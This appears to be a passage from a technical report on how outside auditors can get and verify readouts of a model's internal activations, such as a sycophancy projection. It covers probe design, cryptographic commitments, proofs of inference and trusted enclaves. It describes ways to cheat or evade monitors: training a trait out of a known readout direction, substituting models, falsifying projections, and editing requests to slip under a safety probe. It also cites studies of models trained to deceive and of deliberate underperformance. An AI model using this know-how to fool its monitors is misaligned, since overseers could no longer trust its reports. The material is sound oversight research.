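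She could instead ask for a block of projections like the one in the lie audit and train her own probe on it. This lets her define the trait herself and test for forms of flattery the developer never considered. She needs labelled replies, perhaps a hundred if the lie audit is a guide. If she makes them by instructing the model to flatter, her probe may learn to detect the instruction.

It matters who picks the directions in the block. Write R for the d × k matrix whose columns are the k directions. From an activation h the auditor receives the k numbers Rᵀh. If she fits a linear probe with weights u to them, its output before the offset is

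u·(Rᵀh) = (Ru)·h

so her probe is equivalent to one on the full activation with weights Ru. She can build only those probes whose weights are combinations of the k directions. If the developer picks directions that are all unrelated to flattery, no choice of u will help.

A developer who knows a readout direction in advance could train a model to keep flattery out of it. Drawing the directions at random after the developer has fixed the model prevents this. Suppose the auditor and the developer together draw the entries of R, the matrix whose k columns are the readout directions, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k. For any difference δ between two activations that existed before the draw, the squared length of Rᵀδ equals that of δ on average, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/k), or about 9% for k = 256. If the activations have 4,000 entries, these 256 readouts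 still miss 3,744 dimensions, but δ almost certainly does not lie entirely within them.

The projections preserve the unwanted variation between replies as well as the signal. If that variation were equally strong in all 4,000 directions, compressing the activation to 256 numbers would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio to √(256/4,000), or about a quarter, of its original value. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which may be why the lie detectors lost so little. A weak form of sycophancy could still be undetectable amid the noise, so auditors have good reason to ask for the declared projection alongside the random block.

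### Tokens, layers and thresholds

With per-token values, the auditor can choose her own pooling rule and find short bursts of flattery. She can't tell from the lie audit how much this would help, because it used only averages over the reply. Its users asked for answers of one or two sentences, and in the wrong-choice setting each reply was a single letter, so averaging had little chance to dilute a short burst. An assistant's comments on a business plan might run to several hundred tokens, and averaging could dilute a burst more.

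If the developer refuses to share per-token values, the auditor can ask for several summaries of each reply. The eight log-probability numbers are a useful template because they include the mean, minimum and standard deviation over tokens, as well as the reply's length. For a projection, she could start with the mean and maximum.

The lie audit supports asking for one layer before asking for many. The researchers found that a layer near the output was enough to detect lies the model had been told to tell. But they always revealed layers from the output inward and measured what each added to those before it, so they did not test whether a middle layer alone would have done better or worse. On Mistral, revealing the layer 60% of the way through the network, after the one at 80%, still added 0.013 to 0.024. The developer in the running example uses a middle layer, so an auditor with a limited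 allowance might ask for that layer and one near the output.

An auditor loses a lot of statistical power if she gets flags instead of raw values. Suppose the projections follow a normal distribution and she wants to detect a small shift in their mean. With the threshold at the average, she needs about 1.6 times as many flags as raw values for the same precision. With the threshold two standard deviations above the average, which flags about 2% of replies, she needs 7.6 times as many, or about 3,000 flags to match 400 raw projections. Raw values also let her calculate an AUROC or try other thresholds.

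Developers have a reason to prefer flags when a probe guards a live system. An attacker who sees raw scores can make small edits to a forbidden request and keep each one that lowers the score, while a flag changes only when the score crosses the threshold. As a compromise, the developer can round each projection to one of 16 evenly spaced levels that cover six standard deviations, which gives the auditor at most four bits per reply. The rounding adds only about 1% to the variance but hides the effect of many small edits.

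### What readouts reveal about the model

Developers worry that outsiders will copy a model, learn how it works or find ways around its safeguards. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary access to a model's outputs to extract its training data, train cheaper imitations and break its safeguards. Readouts add to a risk that exists once the model is on sale.

The blind subspace protects the developer by limiting what the auditor can learn. With k fixed linear readouts of a d-dimensional activation, this subspace has at least d − k dimensions, so the auditor learns at most k dimensions of each activation, however many prompts she sends.

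The limit holds only if the directions stay fixed. The toy activation h = (2, 1, 3) has a projection of 3 onto the direction v = (0, 3, 4) and a projection of 2 onto a second direction, (1, 0, 0). From these, the auditor can work out that h has the form (2, 1 + 4t, 3 − 3t) for some number t. If the developer also lets her use (0, 1, 0), she gets 1, so t = 0 and she knows the whole activation. In a real model, she would need as many independent directions as the activation has entries, all applied to the same text. A developer should therefore cap the total number of directions, including those given to other auditors, because auditors might pool their results.

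Log-probabilities show what can happen without such a cap. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use them to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its hidden layers. A language model computes log-probabilities from logits, which it gets by multiplying its last hidden activation by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. There may be 100,000 logits, but if the activation has 4,000 entries, the lists of logits from many prompts span only 4,000 dimensions. Anyone who collects enough complete lists can find the width by counting those dimensions. With 256 projections, the same method gives at most 256, a limit the auditor already knew.

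The limit is on dimensions, but a few dimensions may contain what the developer most wants to protect. The random projections in the lie audit preserved almost everything that a linear probe could use to detect lies. They would probably also preserve other strong signals, such as the topic of a conversation. This matters little when the auditor wrote the conversation herself, but much more when the readouts come from real users' messages. An auditor with enough texts and scores could also train an imitation of a safety probe and use it to search privately for requests that the probe would miss.

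In the running example, the auditor might request readouts for 1,000 replies, 400 to the developer's prompts and 600 to her own. She would receive the sycophancy projection and 256 random projections for each reply, which makes 257,000 numbers in total. At 200 tokens per reply, the full activations at that layer would contain 800 million numbers. The developer would disclose about 0.03% as many, and the auditor could train her own probe.

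### Controlling what leaves the developer's servers

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, would build limits of this kind into the infrastructure. The model would run on confidential-computing hardware, which protects data during processing. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" would give evaluators analytical signals from inside the model without exposing its raw parameters. Anything they took away would pass through "governed egress", which would limit how much they could extract. The proposal describes three ways to deploy the system that divide trust differently among the parties.

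This design would suit a block of projections. The exit could enforce a fixed set of directions, a level of rounding and a total number of values, so the auditor would not have to rely on the developer to select what she sees. According to the proposal, the underlying hardware is ready for production, but the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested, so an auditor cannot yet ask a developer to use it.

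*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) takes a risk-management approach. The report, written for the British defence and security think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its matrix gives indicative severity ratings for seven security risks under each of six types of access, which range from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. The risks are model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. The report matches these risks with technical, procedural and contractual safeguards.

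The auditor and developer can use a matrix like this to discuss a particular request. Model manipulation is hardly an issue, because a readout does not let the auditor change anything. Stolen credentials and lingering access are risks for any interface, and temporary accounts reduce both. Jailbreaks are a serious concern for raw scores from a live safety probe but a minor one for a sycophancy projection that isn't used as a safeguard, so the developer would have to explain why the same restrictions should apply to both. The ratings reflect expert judgement, though, and Hurel and colleagues describe the matrix as an evolving contribution.

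### What access rules require

Charnock and colleagues' three access levels cover information and time as well as access to the model. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Model access it adds | Readouts available |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, earlier training checkpoints, versions without safety training, the option to switch filters off | None |
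| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, responses of safety classifiers | Log-probabilities and the outputs of existing safety probes |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards a custom objective, the classifiers themselves | Any the auditor wants to compute |

A trait projection falls between AL2 and AL3. In their general taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues classify viewing a model's activations as grey-box access, their label for AL2, but they include activations and safety filter thresholds only at AL3 when they define the levels. They think frontier developers could provide AL2 access today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

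The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it in technical terms. Its standard can be met by best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They acknowledge that this is their own interpretation and that others may read the Code differently.

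Charnock and colleagues describe several provisions of the Code that affect an audit of readouts, though none, as they describe them, guarantees an auditor a trait projection. Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators who monitor a released model access to its written reasoning and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.2 concerns drawing out a model's full capabilities, and they suggest that developers could provide activations under it to help detect a model that deliberately underperforms. Appendix 3.3 requires tests of whether safeguards work, including against attack, which supports a request for the outputs of safety probes. Appendix 3.4 covers past evaluation results and test sets where they are relevant, and under it at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

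American rules give auditors less to rely on. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, that category is so narrow that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would add audit requirements for frontier developers.

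The auditor usually has to negotiate for readouts. The voluntary AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, which Charnock and colleagues quote, helps her case because it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". How much access is sufficient depends on the claim. To confirm that the 400 projections average 1.8, she needs those projections and some assurance of where they came from. If the developer wants her to confirm "low sycophancy", she can reasonably ask to use her own prompts and to get readouts that the developer did not design.

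## Checking that the numbers come from the named model and probe

Before the auditor can confirm even that the 400 projections average 1.8, she needs evidence that they came from the right computation. Four things could be false:

- **The model.** The developer may have run a more candid version than the one it plans to release.
- **The input.** It may have run the right model on a different text, as in the substitution that Goyal and colleagues simulated in their manipulation audit.
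- **The probe.** It may have used a different direction, layer, pooling rule or threshold from the one it declared.
- **The arithmetic.** It may have reported 1.8 when the computation gave 2.8.

Any of these can happen by mistake, for example if an engineer loads the wrong version of the weights. The checks below catch such mistakes as well as fraud. The first check takes the least effort, and most of the others build on it.

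### Committing before the auditor reveals her prompts

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte number. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. If the developer commits to the weights by publishing their hash on Monday, and the auditor reveals her prompts on Tuesday, the developer cannot retune the model to those prompts without changing the hash. The developer should also commit to everything else that affects the reported numbers, including the direction, the layer, the message format, the pooling rule and any threshold.

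A plain hash can reveal a secret that has few possible values. If the developer hashes a threshold with two decimal places, the auditor can hash every value from 0.00 to 10.00 and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by appending a long random number, called a salt, to the threshold before hashing it. Dahlem and Vieira use salted commitments because even when it is hard to find a second file with the same hash, the hash may still reveal what is in the first.

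A developer can commit to a long list with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. To show later that a particular projection was on the list of 400, the developer reveals that entry and nine hashes, which total 288 bytes.

Commitments take little computation. At one gigabyte a second, hashing the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 seconds, and the developer does it once. The auditor has to trust only the hash function. But a commitment shows only that the files have not changed since the developer committed to them. The developer could still have used other files to compute the projections, or could give users a different model.

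### Recomputing a random sample

The most direct check is to compute some of the numbers again. The developer first hands over all its projections. The auditor then picks m replies at random, and someone with access to the committed weights and direction recomputes their projections. This could be a third party working at the developer's offices or an isolated machine that both sides trust. If a fraction f of the projections are false, the probability of catching at least one is

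1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 5%, 59 checks give a probability of just over 95%. The formula allows the same reply to come up twice. If the auditor instead picks from the projections of 400 replies without repeats, 55 checks are enough to exceed 95%.

The number of projections the developer has to falsify depends on the claim. To lower the average of 400 projections from 3.1 to 1.8, the developer must take 520 off their total. If a projection more than 5 too low would look implausible, the developer has to falsify at least 104 of them, and ten checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A claim that no reply projects above 6 is much harder to check, because the developer may need to falsify only one projection. In that case, checking 59 different projections has only a 15% chance of finding it.

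Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, adapt this method to models too large for a trusted execution environment. Such an environment is hardware that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the model into blocks of layers. The provider saves the activations at the boundaries between blocks and sends the client their hashes. The client picks some blocks, and the trusted hardware recomputes each one from its saved input without releasing the weights. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the client checks ten, the probability of detection is about 65%. The client has to choose the blocks after the hashes arrive, because a provider that knew the choice in advance could compute only those blocks honestly.

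A projection at a middle layer depends only on the layers up to that one, so an auditor checking the projection of a finished reply doesn't need to run the later layers. To check that the model also wrote the reply, she needs to run all of them. Even then, she learns only how likely the model was to write it, because models usually choose tokens partly at random.

Jin and colleagues measured the overhead mainly for fine-tuning, where saving and hashing the boundary activations of a 14-billion-parameter model added 11% to 28% to the running time. Checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes, but each block covered several training steps, so these times do not apply directly to a single reply.

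Recomputing honest results rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because different chips and software round differently. The auditor therefore has to accept some discrepancy, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the rounding errors in replies were too large for a meaningful guarantee. Using 32-bit numbers made the errors 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

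A tolerance on the activations can be far too loose for a projection. Suppose the auditor accepts any recomputed activation that differs from the original h by a vector δ whose length is at most a fraction ε of the length of h. The projection can then change by

|v·δ| / ‖v‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖h‖

If h has length 100 and ε is 2% (both invented), the projection could be wrong by as much as 2, which is more than the improvement the developer claims. The auditor should therefore compare the projections themselves and also check whether the differences mostly have the same sign. Rounding errors should largely cancel over 59 replies, whereas a developer that wanted a lower average would push every projection down.

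### Fingerprints from hidden states

Recomputing the numbers requires someone who can run the model. Fingerprinting schemes are meant to identify the model from extra numbers it returns with each reply. Much of this work builds on SVIP, a protocol for people who rent computing power from small companies to run open-source models. Such a company could save money by running a smaller model than the one the user paid for.

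The text of a reply is weak evidence of which model wrote it. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 90,000 prompts to distinguish the replies of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from those of six smaller models. The classifier rejected the right model 36% of the time and accepted a wrong one 59% of the time.

SVIP uses activations instead. The provider passes the model's last-layer activations on the prompt through a small network and returns the result, which is about 4 KB. The user feeds this into a second small network that predicts a label computed from the prompt, such as which words it contains. A platform trains both networks only on activations from the requested model, so the prediction should fail if the activations come from another model. It should also fail if the provider reuses activations saved from a different prompt.

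In tests on five open models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly flagged an honest provider on 3.5% of queries on average and accepted a smaller substitute model on fewer than 3%. Verification took less than a hundredth of a second per query. Sun and colleagues calculate that combining 30 independent queries reduces both error rates to below one in 100,000.

In the simplest form of the protocol, a provider that knew the right label could cheat by searching for a vector that produced it, without running any language model. This worked 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore makes the task depend on a secret that the platform gives to the user. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* points out that the platform has to keep refreshing these secrets, because a provider can pose as a user to recover them. The auditor also has to trust whoever trained the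 two networks, which for a closed model would have to be the developer or someone it had given access to the weights.

In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) criticises SVIP because the provider gives its evidence only when asked. The provider could therefore write its replies with a cheap model and run the requested model only to answer the checks. Liu's alternative requires the provider to commit to its evidence when it sends the reply.

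The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large fixed set. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at a published layer. It puts these records in a Merkle tree and sends the root with the reply. The verifier then picks tokens at random, and the provider opens their records. The verifier compares these records with a public library of 96 reference patterns from the requested model and rejects the session if the average deviation exceeds a threshold.

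The scheme rejected all 17 substitutes that Liu tried on three models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, including substitutes trained to imitate the requested model's features. All 17 passed an SVIP-style test in which the provider answered the checks with the real model. For the smallest model, Liu set the threshold at the highest deviation among 112 honest runs, so up to about 2.6% of honest runs might still exceed it. The commitment added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it handled one at a time.

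A provider can still pass by running both models, one to write the reply and the other to produce the evidence. Liu measured that this takes 0.97 times as long as honest service, so the provider saves almost nothing by cheating. That is a good deterrent for a provider trying to save money. But a developer under audit would want a favourable finding, and the cost of running a second model on a few hundred prompts would hardly matter.

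Liu also acknowledges that the commitment does not prove that the provider computed the recorded features from that prompt and reply. Neither Liu's scheme nor SVIP checks the sycophancy projection, so a developer could pass either test and then report any projection.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that an output follows from an input and a committed set of weights, without the verifier having to run the model. General-purpose proofs are slow. One earlier system took around 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

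The random-path protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds because it checks only a small part of the computation. The researchers first considered checking neurons chosen at random from the whole network. In their experiments, when two models gave different outputs, the inconsistencies were mostly in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass. The protocol instead follows a random path from the output back to the input. This path always crosses the late layers and ends at the prompt, which the developer cannot change.

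The protocol gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof would. The guarantee covers substitution by a model that behaves substantially differently, and it is based on experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. Several attempts to forge a consistent set of activations failed, but a better attack might succeed. In the running example, the guarantee does not cover a substitute that differs from the named model only in being slightly less sycophantic.

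The protocol also reveals more than readout-only access allows. To check a neuron, the verifier has to see every activation that feeds into it and the weights on those connections. If the auditor used the same test on a projection, she would see all 4,000 entries of the activation and the whole direction. The paper discusses ways to hide these values, but its main protocol does not hide them.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the hidden values. It proves each layer's computation separately. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Every proof also refers to the same published commitment to the weights. If every check passes, the auditor knows, without seeing any activations,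 that the output came from those weights and that input.

The proofs are small, about 83 KB in total for a 12-layer model, but slow to produce. On an ordinary processor, proving one layer took 94 seconds for a model with only 128-entry activations. For GPT-2, whose activations have 768 entries, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a graphics processor, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers in sequence. If the time kept growing with the square of the activation's length, a layer with 4,000-entry activations would take about half an hour. At that speed, an auditor would ask for proofs on only a small sample of replies.

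NanoZK also proves a slightly different computation from the one a developer normally runs, because it replaces functions that are hard to prove with tables of 65,536 values. These tables changed the models' perplexity, a standard measure of how well they predict text, by less than 0.0001. The effect on a projection is probably tiny too, but Wang did not measure it.

The proof covers the model but not the probe. To cover the sycophancy projection, the developer would stop the chain at the middle layer and add a proof that the committed activations, the committed direction and the pooling rule give the reported number. This added step needs far less computation than the layers before it.

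### A proof of the score alone

*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) presents a monitor that tests whether a system's answer is faithful to the documents it retrieved. The monitor averages the activations over parts of the answer and measures their distance from a vector that represents the evidence, giving more weight to directions in which the differences normally vary little. A large distance suggests that the documents do not support the answer. The AUROC was 0.942 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on medical questions.

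The monitor can also produce a zero-knowledge proof that the distance was below the threshold. Yu and colleagues call this "public verification" of the audit, but the proof covers only the distance calculation, not the model's forward pass (the computation that produced the activations).

The activation h = (2, 1, 3) and the invented vector (0, 1.8, 2.4) both have a projection of 3 on the toy direction v = (0, 3, 4). A developer that had never run the model could therefore use the invented vector in a valid proof that the projection is 3. Publishing a hash of the activations in advance would fix which vector the developer used, but it would not show that the vector came from the model.

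A proof of this kind guards against an altered threshold or an arithmetic error, provided that the developer has committed to the probe. The reported times are 0.77 milliseconds for the score and 11.2 milliseconds for the proof. The proof time is surprisingly short, given that the distance calculation for 4,096-entry activations involves about 17 million multiplications and Dahlem and Vieira needed 6.4 seconds to prove a much smaller calculation. An auditor should ask to see the proof run at full size before relying on that speed.

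### Running the audit on trusted hardware

An auditor does not need proofs of individual steps if the whole computation runs in a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a hash of the software loaded there, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The auditor compares this hash with the hash of the software she agreed to and sends her prompts only if they match.

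In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed such a system for safety benchmarks. The developer uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted code and test data. The enclave runs the code and publishes an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data. If the auditor's code computed a projection, the same attestation would cover the model, the input, the probe and the arithmetic. Users who connect to a model in an enclave can also check that its hash matches the audited model's, which can show that the developer deployed the model the auditor tested.

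The prototype was expensive because its enclaves could not use graphics processors. It ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. Each token was about 48 times as expensive as on a graphics processor. Using an ordinary processor raised the cost 21.7 times, and the enclave multiplied that by 2.2. Schnabl and colleagues expect a system with suitable graphics processors to have an overhead of as little as five times.

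Fitting the model into memory also required rounding its weights to 4 bits. The rounded model scored 51% on a general-knowledge benchmark, compared with 59% for the original. The enclave can attest that it made the rounded version from the original, but rounding changes activations. An auditor who measured projections on the rounded model would have to show that those projections were close to the original's.

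More recently, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, ran a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private prompts. The evaluators did this without seeing the weights or showing Google the prompts. The paper puts the computing overhead below 5%, citing an NVIDIA article and reporting no measurement of its own. It describes legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

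Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, although its source code is public. And Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test.

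These weaknesses would matter more for a readout than for the benchmark, because the benchmark's evaluators could at least read the replies. If nobody has inspected the code that extracts the activations, the attestation shows that some fixed program produced the projection, but not that the program did what the developer says. The auditor should therefore insist on reading that code, even if the rest stays secret.

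### Spreading the work between developer and auditor

Many audit claims state a share or an average, such as "12% of replies flatter the user". *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how a developer can do most of the work to support such a claim without the auditor having to trust the developer.

Suppose the auditor will accept the figure if it is within 2 percentage points of the truth and wants to reject it if it is off by 7 or more. The gap between these limits is g = 0.05. Without help, she has to judge a number of replies proportional to 1/g² (1/g² = 400). In the simplest protocol, she draws that many requests and the developer labels all the replies. She checks that the labels give the claimed share, then rechecks a random sample of them, with a size proportional to 1/g (1/g = 20). If the labels give a share that is wrong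 by g, at least a fraction g of them must be false, so the formula for random sampling applies again, and 59 rechecks catch such a claim with 95% probability.

The auditor has less labelling to do and runs the model less, but Couteau and colleagues prove that she still needs a number of fresh requests proportional to 1/g² if she samples from real use. She can avoid this if both sides generate artificial requests with the same program, but then the result describes those requests rather than real use.

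Honest disagreement about labels reduces the benefit. If the auditor and developer would label a fraction κ of replies differently, the protocol works only when g is greater than 2κ, and the number of labels the auditor has to check is proportional to g/(g − 2κ)². With g = 10%, this expression equals 250 when κ = 4%, compared with 10 when the two sides always agree. People often disagree about whether praise is sincere, so the two sides should compare their labels on a trial set first.

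The method assumes that the model stays the same throughout and that the auditor can get a correct answer for each case she checks. If the claim is about projections, such as the share of replies with a projection above 4, she still needs an enclave, a proof or a trusted person to verify the projection of each selected reply. The method reduces how often she has to use them.

### Certifying the structure of an adapter

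All the checks so far concern particular texts. Dahlem and Vieira's system, ServeGuard, certifies a property of the weights, so the result holds for every text. It applies to adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that a developer adds to an existing model. The existing model must be public, but part of the adapter stays secret.

An adapter of this type is the product of two matrices, B and A. A determines which parts of an activation the adapter reads, and B determines what it writes in response. Let M be a matrix whose rows are the directions that a declared monitor watches. The developer builds the adapter so that

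A = CM

for some matrix C. For any activation h, the adapter then reads Ah = C(Mh), so its response depends only on the numbers Mh that the monitor also receives. If two activations differ only within the monitor's blind subspace, the adapter responds to both in the same way. In the toy case where the monitor watches only the direction (1, 0, 0), an adapter with A = (2, 0, 0) meets the condition and one with A = (2, 0, 1) does not.

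The developer proves in zero knowledge that A = CM, without revealing A or C. The verifier computes M from the public model, so the developer cannot substitute a narrower monitor undetected. For one layer of GPT-2, the basic proof takes 6.4 seconds to produce and 96 milliseconds to verify, and is 5.5 KB. A version that ties the proof to a salted commitment takes 48 seconds to produce and 347 milliseconds to verify, and is 6.0 KB. Covering all 12 layers with this version takes about nine minutes to prove and four seconds to verify. The developer does this once per adapter, regardless of how many replies the model later produces with it.

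The restriction need not make the adapter much less useful. On a model with half a billion parameters, adapters that could read only a quarter of the dimensions kept 98% to 99% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. A monitor with a single sycophancy direction would restrict the adapter far more, because the adapter could then read only one number per token.

The certificate covers only the part of each attention layer that determines what information passes between tokens. It does not cover what the adapter does with the information it receives, so an adapter that flatters users could pass. It also depends on the declared monitor measuring the right directions. The certificate applies to the committed file, so whoever runs the model needs a separate check that the server has loaded that file. In the running example, ServeGuard would help only if the assistant were an adapter on a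 public model.

### Which checks to combine

The checks differ in which of the four possible errors they cover. "Yes" in the table applies to the replies actually checked.

| Check | Model | Input | Probe | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment alone | Fixed, but perhaps not used | No | Fixed, but perhaps not used | No |
| Recomputed sample | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVIP | Statistically | Statistically | No | No |
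| Liu's committed features | Statistically | No | No | No |
| Random path | If behaviour differs substantially | Yes | No | Sampled steps of the model |
| NanoZK | Yes | Yes | No | The model's steps only |
| LatentAudit's proof | No | No | If committed | The score only |
| Enclave with inspected code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Commitments and a recomputed sample are probably enough to check the developer's claim about the average. The developer commits to both versions of the model, the direction and the pooling rule. The auditor then reveals her new prompts, and the developer returns the replies and projections with a Merkle root that fixes them. The auditor picks 59 projections at random to be recomputed, either in an enclave or by someone both sides trust. If the developer claims instead that no reply's projection exceeds some level, she needs every projection recomputed, so it makes more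 sense to run the whole test in an enclave from the start.

None of these checks can show that the direction measures sycophancy. If the developer committed to a direction that responds mainly to exclamation marks, applied it to the right model and proved every step of the calculation, the average of 1.8 would still be weak evidence of sycophancy.

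## Testing whether a score measures the trait it is named after

A direction that responds mainly to exclamation marks could pass every check on where the numbers came from, so the auditor also has to test the direction. She can do this without seeing it, as long as the developer will score finished transcripts that she submits as well as fresh replies. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write new cases and have people who have not seen the scores label them. Include cases in which the trait and its likely lookalikes come apart.
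2. Have the developer fix the probe before it sees the cases, and apply that same probe to all of them.
3. Compare its scores with those of random directions and with the best available detector that uses only the model's outputs.
4. Repeat the test in other styles, formats and topics.
5. Set the threshold on innocent cases alone.
6. Report the detection rate at that threshold as well as the AUROC.

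Most of the experiments behind these steps concern lying. The reasoning applies to sycophancy too, but the figures may not.

### Cases that separate flattery from praise

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a system prompt tells a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

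Suppose a researcher tries to train a truth probe using only ally trials, where the model is honest. On every such trial, the true bit equals the answer that the game prescribes. The "truth" labels are therefore identical to the "prescribed answer" labels, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and training on either set gives the same probe.

On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the true bit is 0. Ignoring ties, the probe's AUROC for truth is

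A = P(s₁ > s₀)

For the prescribed answer, the two groups swap places, so the AUROC is P(s₀ > s₁) = 1 − A. The two AUROCs add up to one whatever the model does.

In the main experiment, rewards had taught Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth across three training runs, but 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score for truth does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from the probe. The probe was tracking the prescribed answer, and a probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations.

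The second probe had the advantage of training on about twice as many examples and on labelled rival trials. It may also have been detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt. When other models had to compute the bit by comparing two numbers, similar probes could still recover it from the later layers, but none of those models deceived rivals reliably.

Perfect aliasing does not always invert a truth probe. Two other models gave rivals the same answer on every trial, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The labels show only that the training data cannot determine which of the two things a probe tracks.

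The developer's sycophancy direction could have the same flaw. If every flattering reply used to build it contained praise and every candid reply contained criticism, it may be a praise direction. The auditor can find out by pairing good and poor work with both kinds of reply. These mean projections are invented:

| | Reply praises the work | Reply criticises the work |
|---|---|---|
| Poor work | 4.0 (flattery) | 1.5 |
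| Good work | 3.5 | 1.0 |

Flattering replies have much higher projections than critical ones, so a test comparing only those two groups would give a high AUROC. But praise raises the projection by 2.5 whether the work is good or poor, and poor work raises it by 0.5 whether the reply is praise or criticism. If the direction measured flattery, praise would raise the projection clearly more for poor work than for good work.

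The auditor can use the same words of praise for both poems, so that wording cannot explain any difference in the projection. If the numbers matched those in the table, the fall from 3.1 to 1.8 could simply mean that the new version gives fewer compliments, including deserved ones.

### Keeping the probe fixed

A developer might retrain its probe for each new model or prompt, which can create score differences that have nothing to do with the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions about how to treat rivals, without changing its weights. Probes retrained on the ally trials for each instruction had AUROCs for truth on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under one instruction and applied unchanged to the other 14, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000.

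Under one instruction, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes had classified new ally trials perfectly, so testing them on more honest examples would not have revealed the difference.

Frozen probes can fail too. Jayabahu trained probes on the version of the game with a stated bit and applied them unchanged to the version in which the model had to infer it. For one model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although probes retrained on the new task reached 1.000. The auditor should treat the frozen probe's score as the main result, because the developer declared that probe, and ask for the retrained score as well. If only the retrained probe works, the information is present but the declared direction does not capture it.

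Once the developer has seen the auditor's cases, it can adjust a revised probe to them, so the auditor needs new cases to test the revision.

### What the labels record

Researchers often produce examples of a trait by telling a model to show it, then label each reply according to the instruction. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) calls this label exposure and separates it from manifestation, which records whether the reply shows the trait. The study used 720 replies from three models acting as AI companions. Half came from prompts meant to induce sycophancy, emotional dependence or invented memories, and only 61.4% of those replies showed the intended trait.

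Shin compared two detectors. One was a linear classifier on the internal representations of a separate 146-million-parameter model that read the replies. The other was a frontier language model acting as a judge, which gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a confidence score. These are their AUROCs:

| Label | Small model's readout | Judge, yes or no | Judge, confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.834 |
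| Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.811 | 0.958 |

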